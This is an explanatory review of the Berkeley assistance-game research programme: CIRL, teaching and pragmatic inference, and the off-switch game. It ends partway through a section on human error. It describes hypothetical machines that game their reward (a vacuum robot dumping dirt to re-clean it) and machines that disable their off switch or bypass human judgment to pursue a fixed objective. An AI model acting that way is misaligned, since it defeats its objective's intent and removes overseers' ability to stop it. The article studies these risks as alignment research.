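# Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: what the research programme produced after 2016

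## The problem the programme set out to solve

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. The two act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the rule that determines it, so the machine has to learn the rule while it helps. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, under the name "CIRL game", to formalise what it called the value alignment problem: how to get an autonomous system to serve the values of the people around it. All four authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of them, Stuart Russell, launched a research centre that year to pursue similar ideas.

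### A machine with the wrong objective

The worry behind the model is much older. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, lectured in Chicago on machines that learn, including checkers programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better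 be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The disasters Wiener described happen only when a machine has the wrong purpose and people cannot step in before the damage is done. A factory owner who checks the warehouse every Friday would lose only a week's bottles. The Berkeley programme worked on both conditions, and much of the later argument about it is over whether a machine that is learning the purpose will also let people step in.

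Russell had been using a domestic version of the story for years. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, considered a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up. They remarked in a footnote that a clever enough robot would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the version in the 2010 edition, in which the robot dumps the dirt it has just collected and cleans it up again. The owner wants a clean floor, but cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

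Designers of real products run into the same difficulty. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that if you ask people what an autonomous car should do, they will answer "collision avoidance", but that a car that pursues this above all drives slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. She had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. Russell's group most often used the example of social media, where companies set recommendation systems to maximise viewing time or "engagement". Computer scientists and users noticed YouTube's system recommending more and more extreme videos, and Quanta Magazine reported research suggesting that this had helped to polarise viewers. Anyone could see the recommendations, but the claim that they changed people's opinions needs separate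 evidence.

### Rewards, beliefs and noisy humans

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it.

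A vacuum robot operates in a world of two squares, both dirty. At each step it can move to the other square, suck up dirt, dump what it has collected, or rest. It receives a reward of 1 each time it sucks up dirt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that cleans its own square, moves across, cleans the second square and then rests collects 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. A robot that alternates between sucking and dumping forever collects 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and no policy collects more. The dumping robot has correctly solved the problem its designer wrote down. If the designer instead subtracts 1 for every dirty square at every step, the robot that cleans both squares and rests scores higher. Anyone can spot and fix the mistake in a world this small, but nobody can list everything the reward should account for in a household or an economy.

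In an MDP, the decision-maker sees the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. Suppose the vacuum robot can sense dirt only in the square where it stands, and a clean square becomes dirty with probability 0.1 at each step. Three steps after leaving a clean square, the robot should assign a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, to that square being dirty again. A probability distribution like this over the hidden facts is called a belief. In a POMDP, using a step to go and look can be worthwhile, because better information improves later choices. The Berkeley researchers would build on this feature. If the human's wishes are part of the hidden state, learning about them can raise the machine's expected reward, so nobody has to program curiosity or politeness as a separate goal.

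The machine still needs a way to form beliefs about a person's wishes from what it observes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng, starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. More than one reward function always fits the behaviour. A woman who walks to her kitchen at seven every morning may want coffee, or breakfast, or the warmest room in the house. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every action equally good. IRL algorithms therefore add a principle for choosing among the candidates. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it with each observation.

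To update, the machine needs a model of how people choose. The simplest assumes that they always take the best action, and real people don't. The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational human, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "noisily expert": the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value,

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)}.$$

Here θ is the reward parameter, the hidden quantity that determines the person's reward function, and Q is the value of action a to someone with that parameter. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random and reveal nothing about θ, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the better option.

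Let θ be either "prefers coffee" or "prefers tea", let the preferred drink be worth 1 and the other 0, and set β to 1. A coffee-lover then picks coffee about 73% of the time. A machine that starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule will put 73% on "prefers coffee" after it sees one cup of coffee, 88% after two and 95% after three. If it had assumed a perfect chooser, it would have been certain after the first cup and given zero probability to the person choosing tea the next day. The noisy model allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer as the difference in value grows. If a man keeps buying cigarettes but wishes he did not want them, a machine using this model will infer only that he wants cigarettes.

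### Two flaws in learning by watching

One simple way to use these tools is to have a machine watch people, infer their reward function by IRL, and then maximise that function. People discussed versions of this plan in the mid-2010s, usually with a large store of recorded human behaviour as the data, and they knew it was naive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two flaws in it, using coffee to illustrate both.

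A person's behaviour in the morning is good evidence that they want coffee. A robot that inferred this reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the person. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats this flaw as easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to achieve a high reward for the human, using what it learns about the human to work out how.

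The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person under observation is performing the task efficiently, as an expert would if nobody were watching. But an expert who makes one cup of coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor teacher. She does not open the cupboard with the backup supplies or show what to do when the pot has sat too long on the heat, because she has no need to. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would explain the steps and demonstrate these things too. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup under guidance and get it wrong. Standard IRL does not allow for any of this, since it treats the human as a source of data and the robot as a passive observer.

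Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Fern and co-workers with an earlier model, described in 2014, of an assistant that must work out which goal a person is pursuing. That model treats the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the problem into a game by making the human a second decision-maker who shares the machine's reward. The human can foresee what the machine will learn from each action, and so has a motive to teach it.

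"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) compares its problem with one that economists have long studied, in which employers reward one thing while hoping for another. Employees have desires of their own, but the paper argues that a machine does not. On this view, a machine is misaligned only because information is missing, since people who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is true by definition of an idealised agent that computes the best policy for whatever reward it receives. The later development of AI has made the assumption more doubtful, because a neural network trained with a correct reward may not pursue that reward in new situations. Few researchers in 2016 clearly separated the question of what the correct reward is from the question of whether a trained system will pursue it, and assistance games address only the first.

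### Berkeley in 2016

The leading AI systems of the time made the idealisation look reasonable. A few years earlier, a reinforcement learning system had taught itself to play Atari video games, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. These programs were very good at maximising a number supplied by the rules of the game. It was natural to expect that more capable successors would also be given an explicit objective, and that choosing it would be the hard part. Nobody yet had a machine that could discuss human preferences in fluent English. Language models have since become the leading systems, and their developers adopted a cruder way of learning from human judgements.

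Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. His co-investigators and collaborators included Abbeel and Dragan, who both work on robots (which is why the early papers refer to a "robot"), the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, and computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the centre. That is about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5–2 million Russell estimated a fully funded centre could spend in its first year and the roughly $7 million a year it could spend later. He already had smaller sums from the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, also lists a $342,727 award from the Future of Life Institute for work on value alignment. Conn (2016)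 announced the centre's launch on that institute's behalf in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* and gave the CIRL paper as an example of the research to come.

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $11,955,246 for CHAI over five years, according to Good Ventures' grant record, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), in which the amount was updated in 2024. By the spring of 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators and about thirty graduate and postdoctoral researchers, which made it large for an AI safety group but tiny by the standards of AI research as a whole.

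The programme was very ambitious for its size. CHAI's mission is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had ended their paper with a similar hope, for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting the centre were more modest and had little to do with any particular theorem. Its staff wanted a well-funded centre at a major university so that students could enter AI safety more easily and mainstream computer scientists would accept it as part of their field. They gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good.

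### What would count as success

These ambitions are the standard for judging the programme. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, claimed that machines built on the new model defer to humans, allow people to switch them off and are provably beneficial "under some conditions". A claim of provable benefit requires theorems, and their value depends on their assumptions. If they assume a correct prior over human rewards and a correct model of human error, they apply to a machine that nobody knows how to build. Results that hold under some misspecification, meaning errors in that prior or model, are far more valuable.

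CHAI also wanted a practical framework, and in 2022 Russell described the work towards one as still in its first phase. Progress can be judged by whether anyone has algorithms that solve assistance games at a useful scale. The 2016 experiments ran on a small grid, with rewards built from three or ten features. A kitchen has far more states, and its owner's preferences involve far more features.

The programme can also be judged by its use in deployed systems. Russell wrote in his report that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, and that the new model had to become the normal approach in mainstream AI. A strict test is whether any working product tracks its uncertainty about what its user wants and uses that uncertainty to decide when to act, ask or stop. A looser test also counts products that learn from human feedback by other means, though it is disputed whether the programme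 deserves any credit for them.

Influence through ideas and people is the hardest of the four measures to apply, and the closest to what Open Philanthropy paid for. A framework can change how others pose their problems even if no engineer implements it. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's team had greatly clarified what researchers should be aiming at. Graduates can also bring ways of thinking to laboratories that never solve an assistance game. But some of them would have gone into AI safety anyway, and other researchers were reaching similar ideas on their own, so a list of alumni and citations gives at best an upper limit on what the programme caused.

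## The cooperative game and its results on teaching

The first theorems about assistance games concern teaching. A person who knows that a machine is inferring what she wants should often act differently than she would alone, and the machine can then infer more from her actions. How much it should infer is still disputed, because a machine that interprets actions as teaching can badly misunderstand someone who isn't trying to teach it.

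### The definition and one round of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a Markov decision process with two decision-makers and a hidden reward parameter:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot, which is their word for the assistant. The components are:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see;
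- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, from which one value θ holds for the whole game;
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over initial states and reward parameters, which both players know;
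- γ, the discount factor.

Suppose θ is either "coffee" or "tea", with equal probability. The game begins with a random draw of θ and the kitchen's initial state, and only the human sees θ. Both players see a cold kettle and two closed cupboards, and each picks an action without knowing what the other will pick. The assistant fills the kettle, which helps in either case, while the human opens the cupboard with the coffee in it. Each then sees what the other did and how the kitchen has changed. The assistant raises its probability of "coffee" by Bayes' rule, using the policy it expects the human to follow, and the next round begins.

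Both players receive the reward for each round, but the assistant can't observe it. The assistant's policy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen so far. If it could observe the reward, it could often deduce θ without observing the human.

The players aim to maximise the same expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the prior. Teaching and learning are worthwhile only as far as they raise that sum.

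### Why the assistant only needs its belief

Planning for two partners who see different things is much harder than planning for one person who sees only part of the world. Each partner has to consider everything the other might have observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially as the game goes on. Computer scientists call the general problem a decentralised POMDP, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

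Assistance games avoid most of this difficulty because they contain only one private fact, the value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a device from control theory, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a plan that covers every possible θ, such as "open the left cupboard if you want coffee and the right one if you want tea". The human then follows the part of the plan that matches her θ.

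The coordinator is a single decision-maker who faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). There are |S|·|Θ| such pairs, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible drinks gives 2,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper shows that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same expected sum of rewards. Solving the POMDP therefore gives the best pair of policies.

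The assistant can therefore forget most of what it has seen. The coordinator and the assistant have watched the same events, so they hold the same belief about θ. If two different histories leave the kitchen in the same state and the assistant with the same belief, any plan for the rest of the game has the same expected reward after either. For example, it doesn't matter whether the assistant became 95% confident in "coffee" through one clear signal or three weak ones. In at least one optimal pair of policies, the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on these and θ.

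The reduction leaves a hard problem because the coordinator chooses among whole plans, each assigning an action to every possible value of θ. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the human alone has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans in each round. The theorem also describes the best that two players can do if they agree on everything before the human learns θ. An engineer can program only the assistant to follow such an agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in their conclusion that programming the human as well is clearly infeasible. The optimal pair of strategies is best treated as a benchmark for what real people and machines could achieve together.

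### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the 2016 paper shows why a person might teach even when she gives up some reward to do so. A human receives a reward of θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

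The assistant gets no further information once it starts work, so it should act as if θ were equal to its average under the assistant's belief. (Theorem 2 of the paper establishes this for every game with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the assistant acts alone.)

A human who acts as if she were alone makes two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. Her output is worth twice the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 2 × ¾ = 1.5. An assistant that sees two paperclips concludes that θ lies between ½ and 1, with a mean of ¾. Ninety paperclips are then worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch. The calculation for staples is symmetrical, so the expected total is 1.5 + 67.5 = 69.

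This human does worst when she is nearly indifferent. At θ = 0.49 she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 0.02 less, but the assistant would have made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. The alternative is worth 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, so the mixed signal is better whenever that number is below 51/92. She should therefore make one of each when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. The advantage is 5 at θ = ½ and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of the range, so the average gain is the area of a triangle:

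$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{10}{92} \times 5 = \tfrac{25}{92} \approx 0.27.$$

The expected total rises from 69 to about 69.27.

That is an improvement of only 0.4%, but little more was possible. An assistant that knew θ exactly would bring the total to about 69.28, so the human's single hint captures nearly 98% of the possible gain. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a machine that learns from them, but it doesn't show that teaching usually matters much. The gain would be larger in a game where an uninformed assistant makes worse mistakes, and zero in one where a person acting alone already reveals everything relevant. If she overused the hint, making one of each for every θ between ⅓ and ⅔, the total would fall to about 68.1, because the assistant would often produce a mixed batch for someone with a clear preference.

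### Showing a robot around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next simulated a larger problem. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a robot across a grid while the assistant observed. In the second half, the assistant started from a random square and moved alone. The reward for a square depended on how close it was to certain fixed points, three in one version and ten in the other, and θ determined how good or bad it was to be near each one. The assistant estimated θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a noisily optimal human.

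The "expert" human simply collected as much reward as possible, which usually meant going straight to the best spot and staying there. The "instructive" human chose the path τ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

Here φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, and its product with θ is the reward she collects. The vector φ_θ holds the average feature totals the assistant would expect from someone with her θ. The penalty therefore makes her choose a path typical of her preferences as a whole, and η sets how much reward she will give up for this. In the paper's illustration, the instructive human visits both good areas, while the expert visits only one and teaches the assistant little about the rest of the map.

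The researchers tested both kinds of human on the same 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the assistant lost by not knowing θ, and two measures of distance between the inferred reward and the true one. The F statistics were all above 962 (p < 0.0001), so the advantage was extremely consistent, but they don't measure how large it was in terms of reward. On the two distance measures, the gap was wider with three features than with ten, which the researchers took to mean that fewer features are easier to teach.

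The experiments also varied how reliable the assistant expected the human to be, and the assistant lost least when it expected moderate reliability. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human can't show it which value of θ is hers, because many values lead to the same perfect path.

The experiment used programs to simulate the humans, and the one that taught used a formula fitted to the assistant's learning method. The results show that a teacher who understands the learner can do much better than an expert who ignores it. From this the paper predicts that experienced users of such systems will start giving lessons instead of expert demonstrations, but this prediction needs testing on people.

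### Learning and acting at the same time

In both the office-supplies game and the grid, the human demonstrates first, and then the assistant works alone with what it has learned. Most systems that learn from human feedback also separate learning from acting, first learning a reward model and then training a policy to maximise it. Rohin Shah, a CHAI researcher who later joined DeepMind, argued with colleagues that this separation rules out useful behaviour. They presented the argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2020. According to the abstract for a University of Cambridge talk, *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, a single policy in an assistance game can both infer human preferences and act on them.

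One of Shah's examples is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is out of the room. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need dough, so a good assistant makes the dough now and waits until she returns to choose the filling. A system that must finish learning before it acts can either guess the filling and start, or wait for her to return before making the dough. Both are worse.

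An assistant's belief is part of its state, so it can foresee that it will know more later and can value a plan that leaves the choice open. A reward learner treats its estimate of the reward as final once it starts to act, so it gives no value to an answer it might hear in ten minutes. Suppose that the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that the three fillings are equally likely, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. A guess is then worth ⅓. With the dough ready, waiting k rounds for a certain answer is worth 0.9^k, so the assistant should be willing to wait up to ten rounds.

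Shah and colleagues used very small environments to examine what good assistants do. Their argument is about what a policy can do in principle, and a designer could recover part of the advantage more simply by alternating short periods of learning and acting, or by adding a rule that common steps come first. The assistance game is attractive because nobody has to think of the rule in advance. The robot uses the same calculation to decide to make dough and to determine when a question is worth asking and when the answer wouldn't change anything.

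### Reading an action as a message

An assistant that knows its owner may be teaching can learn from what she chooses not to do. But it then has to reason about what she thinks it believes, and she has to reason about that in turn, with no obvious end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) ends this regress by using models from cognitive science of how human teachers choose examples and how pupils interpret them. The paper calls a human "pedagogic" if she takes into account what the assistant will learn from her actions, and an assistant "pragmatic" if it assumes she does this when it interprets them. A "literal" assistant interprets her actions as if she were working alone.

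Their human is still Boltzmann-rational, but the value of her action now depends on the assistant's belief b:

$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

An action can thus have a high value because of what the assistant will conclude from it. The assistant uses the same formula as the likelihood in its Bayesian update, so the update and Q depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues solved for both together, working backwards from the last step of the game. The human in their model cares only about getting the meal cooked, so she teaches only as far as it helps with the cooking.

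The test used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast, and the human cannot or will not tell it the recipe. In one run, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She takes the same actions with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach on that turn if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

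In ChefWorld games with four recipes and no initial bias, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human cooked the right dish 97% of the time at β = 5. A literal robot and a human who ignored the robot's beliefs did so 46% of the time. With a perfectly rational human, the two pairs succeeded 100% and 71% of the time. At β = 1, where the human's choices are very noisy, they succeeded 29% and 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each robot was paired with the kind of human it assumed, so these results don't show what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching.

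Fisac and colleagues pointed out another weakness, that a signal works only if both players agree on its meaning. Suppose the human can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red is the natural convention, but pressing red for blue is just as stable, because if the robot uses the reversed code, the human does best to use it too. People usually settle such cases by choosing whatever seems most obvious, but the model doesn't account for obviousness. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, takes another approach by studying a human and an assistant who interact many times. It measures the pair's "assistance regret", which is how far their total reward falls short of what the best joint policy would have achieved in hindsight, and gives what it describes as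 the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting.

### The ceiling on literal inference

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) proved that a literal assistant can fail to do what its owner wants, however rational the owner is, even in a game with two blocks left to place. A human and an assistant are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places a block, and then the assistant places the last one. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

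Let b be the assistant's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. A perfectly rational person working alone always goes to the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, side and top are equally good, so the literal assistant expects her to choose the side half the time. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

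The assistant's probability for the wide shape rises only from 0.3 to 0.46. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the human puts her block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and finishes it with the side block. Whenever b is below ⅓, neither placement gets her the wide shape. Making her more rational wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes that she is perfectly rational.

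Lazarski and Fisac prove a more general version of the ceiling for games with any number of goals. A literal assistant can never become certain of a goal from a single action if that action would also be optimal for another goal the assistant considers possible. They leave out unusual moves, such as dropping a block on the far side of the table, and the human in this game cannot state the goal in words.

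A pragmatic assistant exceeds the ceiling by considering how the human would act with a literal one. Take a literal assistant that also makes random errors, with its rationality parameter set to 1 and the prior still at 0.3. If it sees a side block, it replies with another side block about 46% of the time. If it sees a top block, it replies with a side block about 88% of the time. A human who wants the tall shape would find the two starting moves equally good if she worked alone, but with this assistant she can expect 1.76 points from starting on top and only 1.08 from starting at the side. If she wants the wide shape, the side is worth 0.92 and the top −0.24. A fully rational human who wants the tall shape will therefore always start on top, so when the pragmatic assistant sees a side block, its probability that she wants the wide shape rises to 1.

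This argument works only if the human responds to very small advantages. If the prior is 0.01 and the imagined literal assistant makes few errors (a rationality parameter of 5), choosing the clearer signal for the tall shape gains her less than a thousandth of a point. Lazarski and Fisac's guarantee holds in the limit of perfect human rationality. It covers what they call action-separable games, in which the human can signal any goal without losing reward. The office-supplies game is not action-separable, because three actions cannot identify every θ and giving the useful hint slightly reduces the reward.

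They call the pragmatic assistant "corrigible" because the human can obtain either shape whatever the assistant initially believed. This is narrower than corrigibility in the usual sense, which covers shutdown and errors anywhere in a system's design. A bad prior is one such error, and the assistant recovers from it here only because the right shape was among those it already considered possible.

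### When the human isn't teaching

Seven years before this result, Milli and Dragan (2019) argued in *Literal or Pedagogic Human* that pragmatic assistants are fragile. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. A person who doesn't mind about the grass will deliberately walk on it if she is teaching the robot, but may happen to take the pavement if she is only going home. A pragmatic robot assumes she is teaching, so when it sees her on the pavement it concludes that the grass is forbidden. If she was only going home, that conclusion is wrong.

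Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, mistaking a literal human, who acts as if she were alone, for a pedagogic one is at least as bad as the opposite mistake. They compared the four pairings of a pragmatic or literal assistant with a pedagogic or literal human. The best pairing is the pragmatic assistant with the pedagogic human, followed by the literal assistant with the pedagogic human, the literal assistant with the literal human, and the pragmatic assistant with the literal human. Adjacent pairings may tie.

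The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal assistant cannot help. Second, with a literal assistant, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, because the literal assistant is the one she is trying to teach. Third, the literal assistant is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic assistant cannot help. Of the four combinations, a pragmatic assistant is therefore best with a pedagogic human and worst with a literal one.

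Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of assistant on human demonstrations from an experiment by Ho and co-workers, which had sixty participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Participants walked across grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or could cost two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Half the design was a control, in which participants earned points for themselves. In the teaching condition, they knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As expected, the pragmatic assistant did worse than the other with people who were not teaching. It also did slightly worse with people who were, but this difference was not statistically significant.

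Part of the reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal assistant's. The real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too, and these happened to reduce the literal assistant's accuracy less.

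A more accurate model of human behaviour does not necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a mixture of the two models, which predicted the demonstrations far better, but the assistant inferred rewards no more accurately. They also constructed a data set of nine observations in which one model assigns four times as much probability to the observed behaviour as the other does. When the models are inverted with Bayes' rule, however, that model gives a lower probability to the true causes (1/8 against 4/27; the paper misprints an exponent in the second number, but its conclusion is right). A model can predict behaviour well by being accurate about details that have no bearing on the reward, and that accuracy does not help an assistant infer the reward.

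Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, no matter how accurate its model of her is, and so gives her more control over the outcome. A literal assistant with a strong prior may ignore her altogether. The table uses their block game to compare the two positions. It gives the probability, calculated from the game's rules, that a perfectly rational human gets the shape she wants.

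| Situation | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant, human not teaching | Pragmatic assistant, human teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.3 for the wide shape, and 30% of people want it | 70% | 65% | 100% |
| Prior of 0.01, and 1% of people want it | 99% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Prior of 0.01, but 50% of people want it | 50% | 75% | 100% |

With an accurate prior of 0.3, the pragmatic assistant does better when more than one person in seven is teaching. With an accurate prior of 0.01, about 98% of people would have to be teaching for it to do better, and Milli and Dragan's caution looks very sensible. But their theorem assumes that the assistant's prior is correct. When the prior is badly wrong, the pragmatic assistant does better even with people who aren't teaching, because it lets their actions overrule the prior. Lazarski and Fisac's reply is strongest in this case, though they support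 it with proofs and computed examples and report no trial with human participants.

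## The off-switch game and other results on uncertainty

A person who switches a machine off reveals something about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to argue that an assistant that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason not to disable its off switch. The programme's claim to make machines safer depends heavily on this result. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the later work is about its assumptions.

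### A switch the machine can disable

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep control of intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop them, even without an instinct for survival, because almost any objective is harder to achieve once the machine is off. Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

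The off-switch game has two players and one proposed action, such as booking a non-refundable flight. The action is worth U to the human, and U can be negative. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing her, and both players receive U.
- It can switch itself off, and both receive 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for 0.

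A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as the assistant would get by acting or by switching itself off. The same must be true on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Suppose the flight is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring to a human who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the good flight and stops the bad one.

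In general, the gain from deferring over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\}.$$

If the assistant would otherwise act, deferring avoids the losses from actions she would block, which come to 4 in the flight example. If it would otherwise switch itself off, deferring gains the benefits of the actions she allows. Δ is positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. An assistant that is certain neither gains nor loses by deferring to a rational human.

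The inequality is an instance of the familiar theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. A machine that will never learn more about its reward can act on the average reward, as the assistant does in the office-supplies game, but an off switch in the hands of someone who knows U lets the machine learn more.

Deferring benefits the assistant only because the human judges whether the action is worth taking. If lightning controlled the switch and the action went ahead with probability q regardless of its value, deferring would yield q times E[U], which is never better than the best of acting and switching off. In 2015 Soares and co-workers tried to solve the problem by modifying a machine's utility function, but at best they made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game,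 the assistant has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The assistant's only aim is to maximise the human's utility.
- The human knows whether the action is good or bad for her and always decides accordingly, and the assistant knows this.
- Asking costs nothing, and the delay does no harm.
- There is only one decision, and her response is the assistant's only further source of information about U.

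Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that much depends on the last of these. If the assistant could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, consult the other source and then decide for itself. The inequality holds for any belief about U, accurate or not, as long as the human is rational. If she can make mistakes, the assistant has to weigh her judgement against its own, and a wrong prior can make it stop deferring, as critics of the programme have stressed.

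### How much human error an assistant should tolerate

Suppose the human gives the wrong response with probability ε, whatever the flight is worth. She then allows a good flight with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring yields

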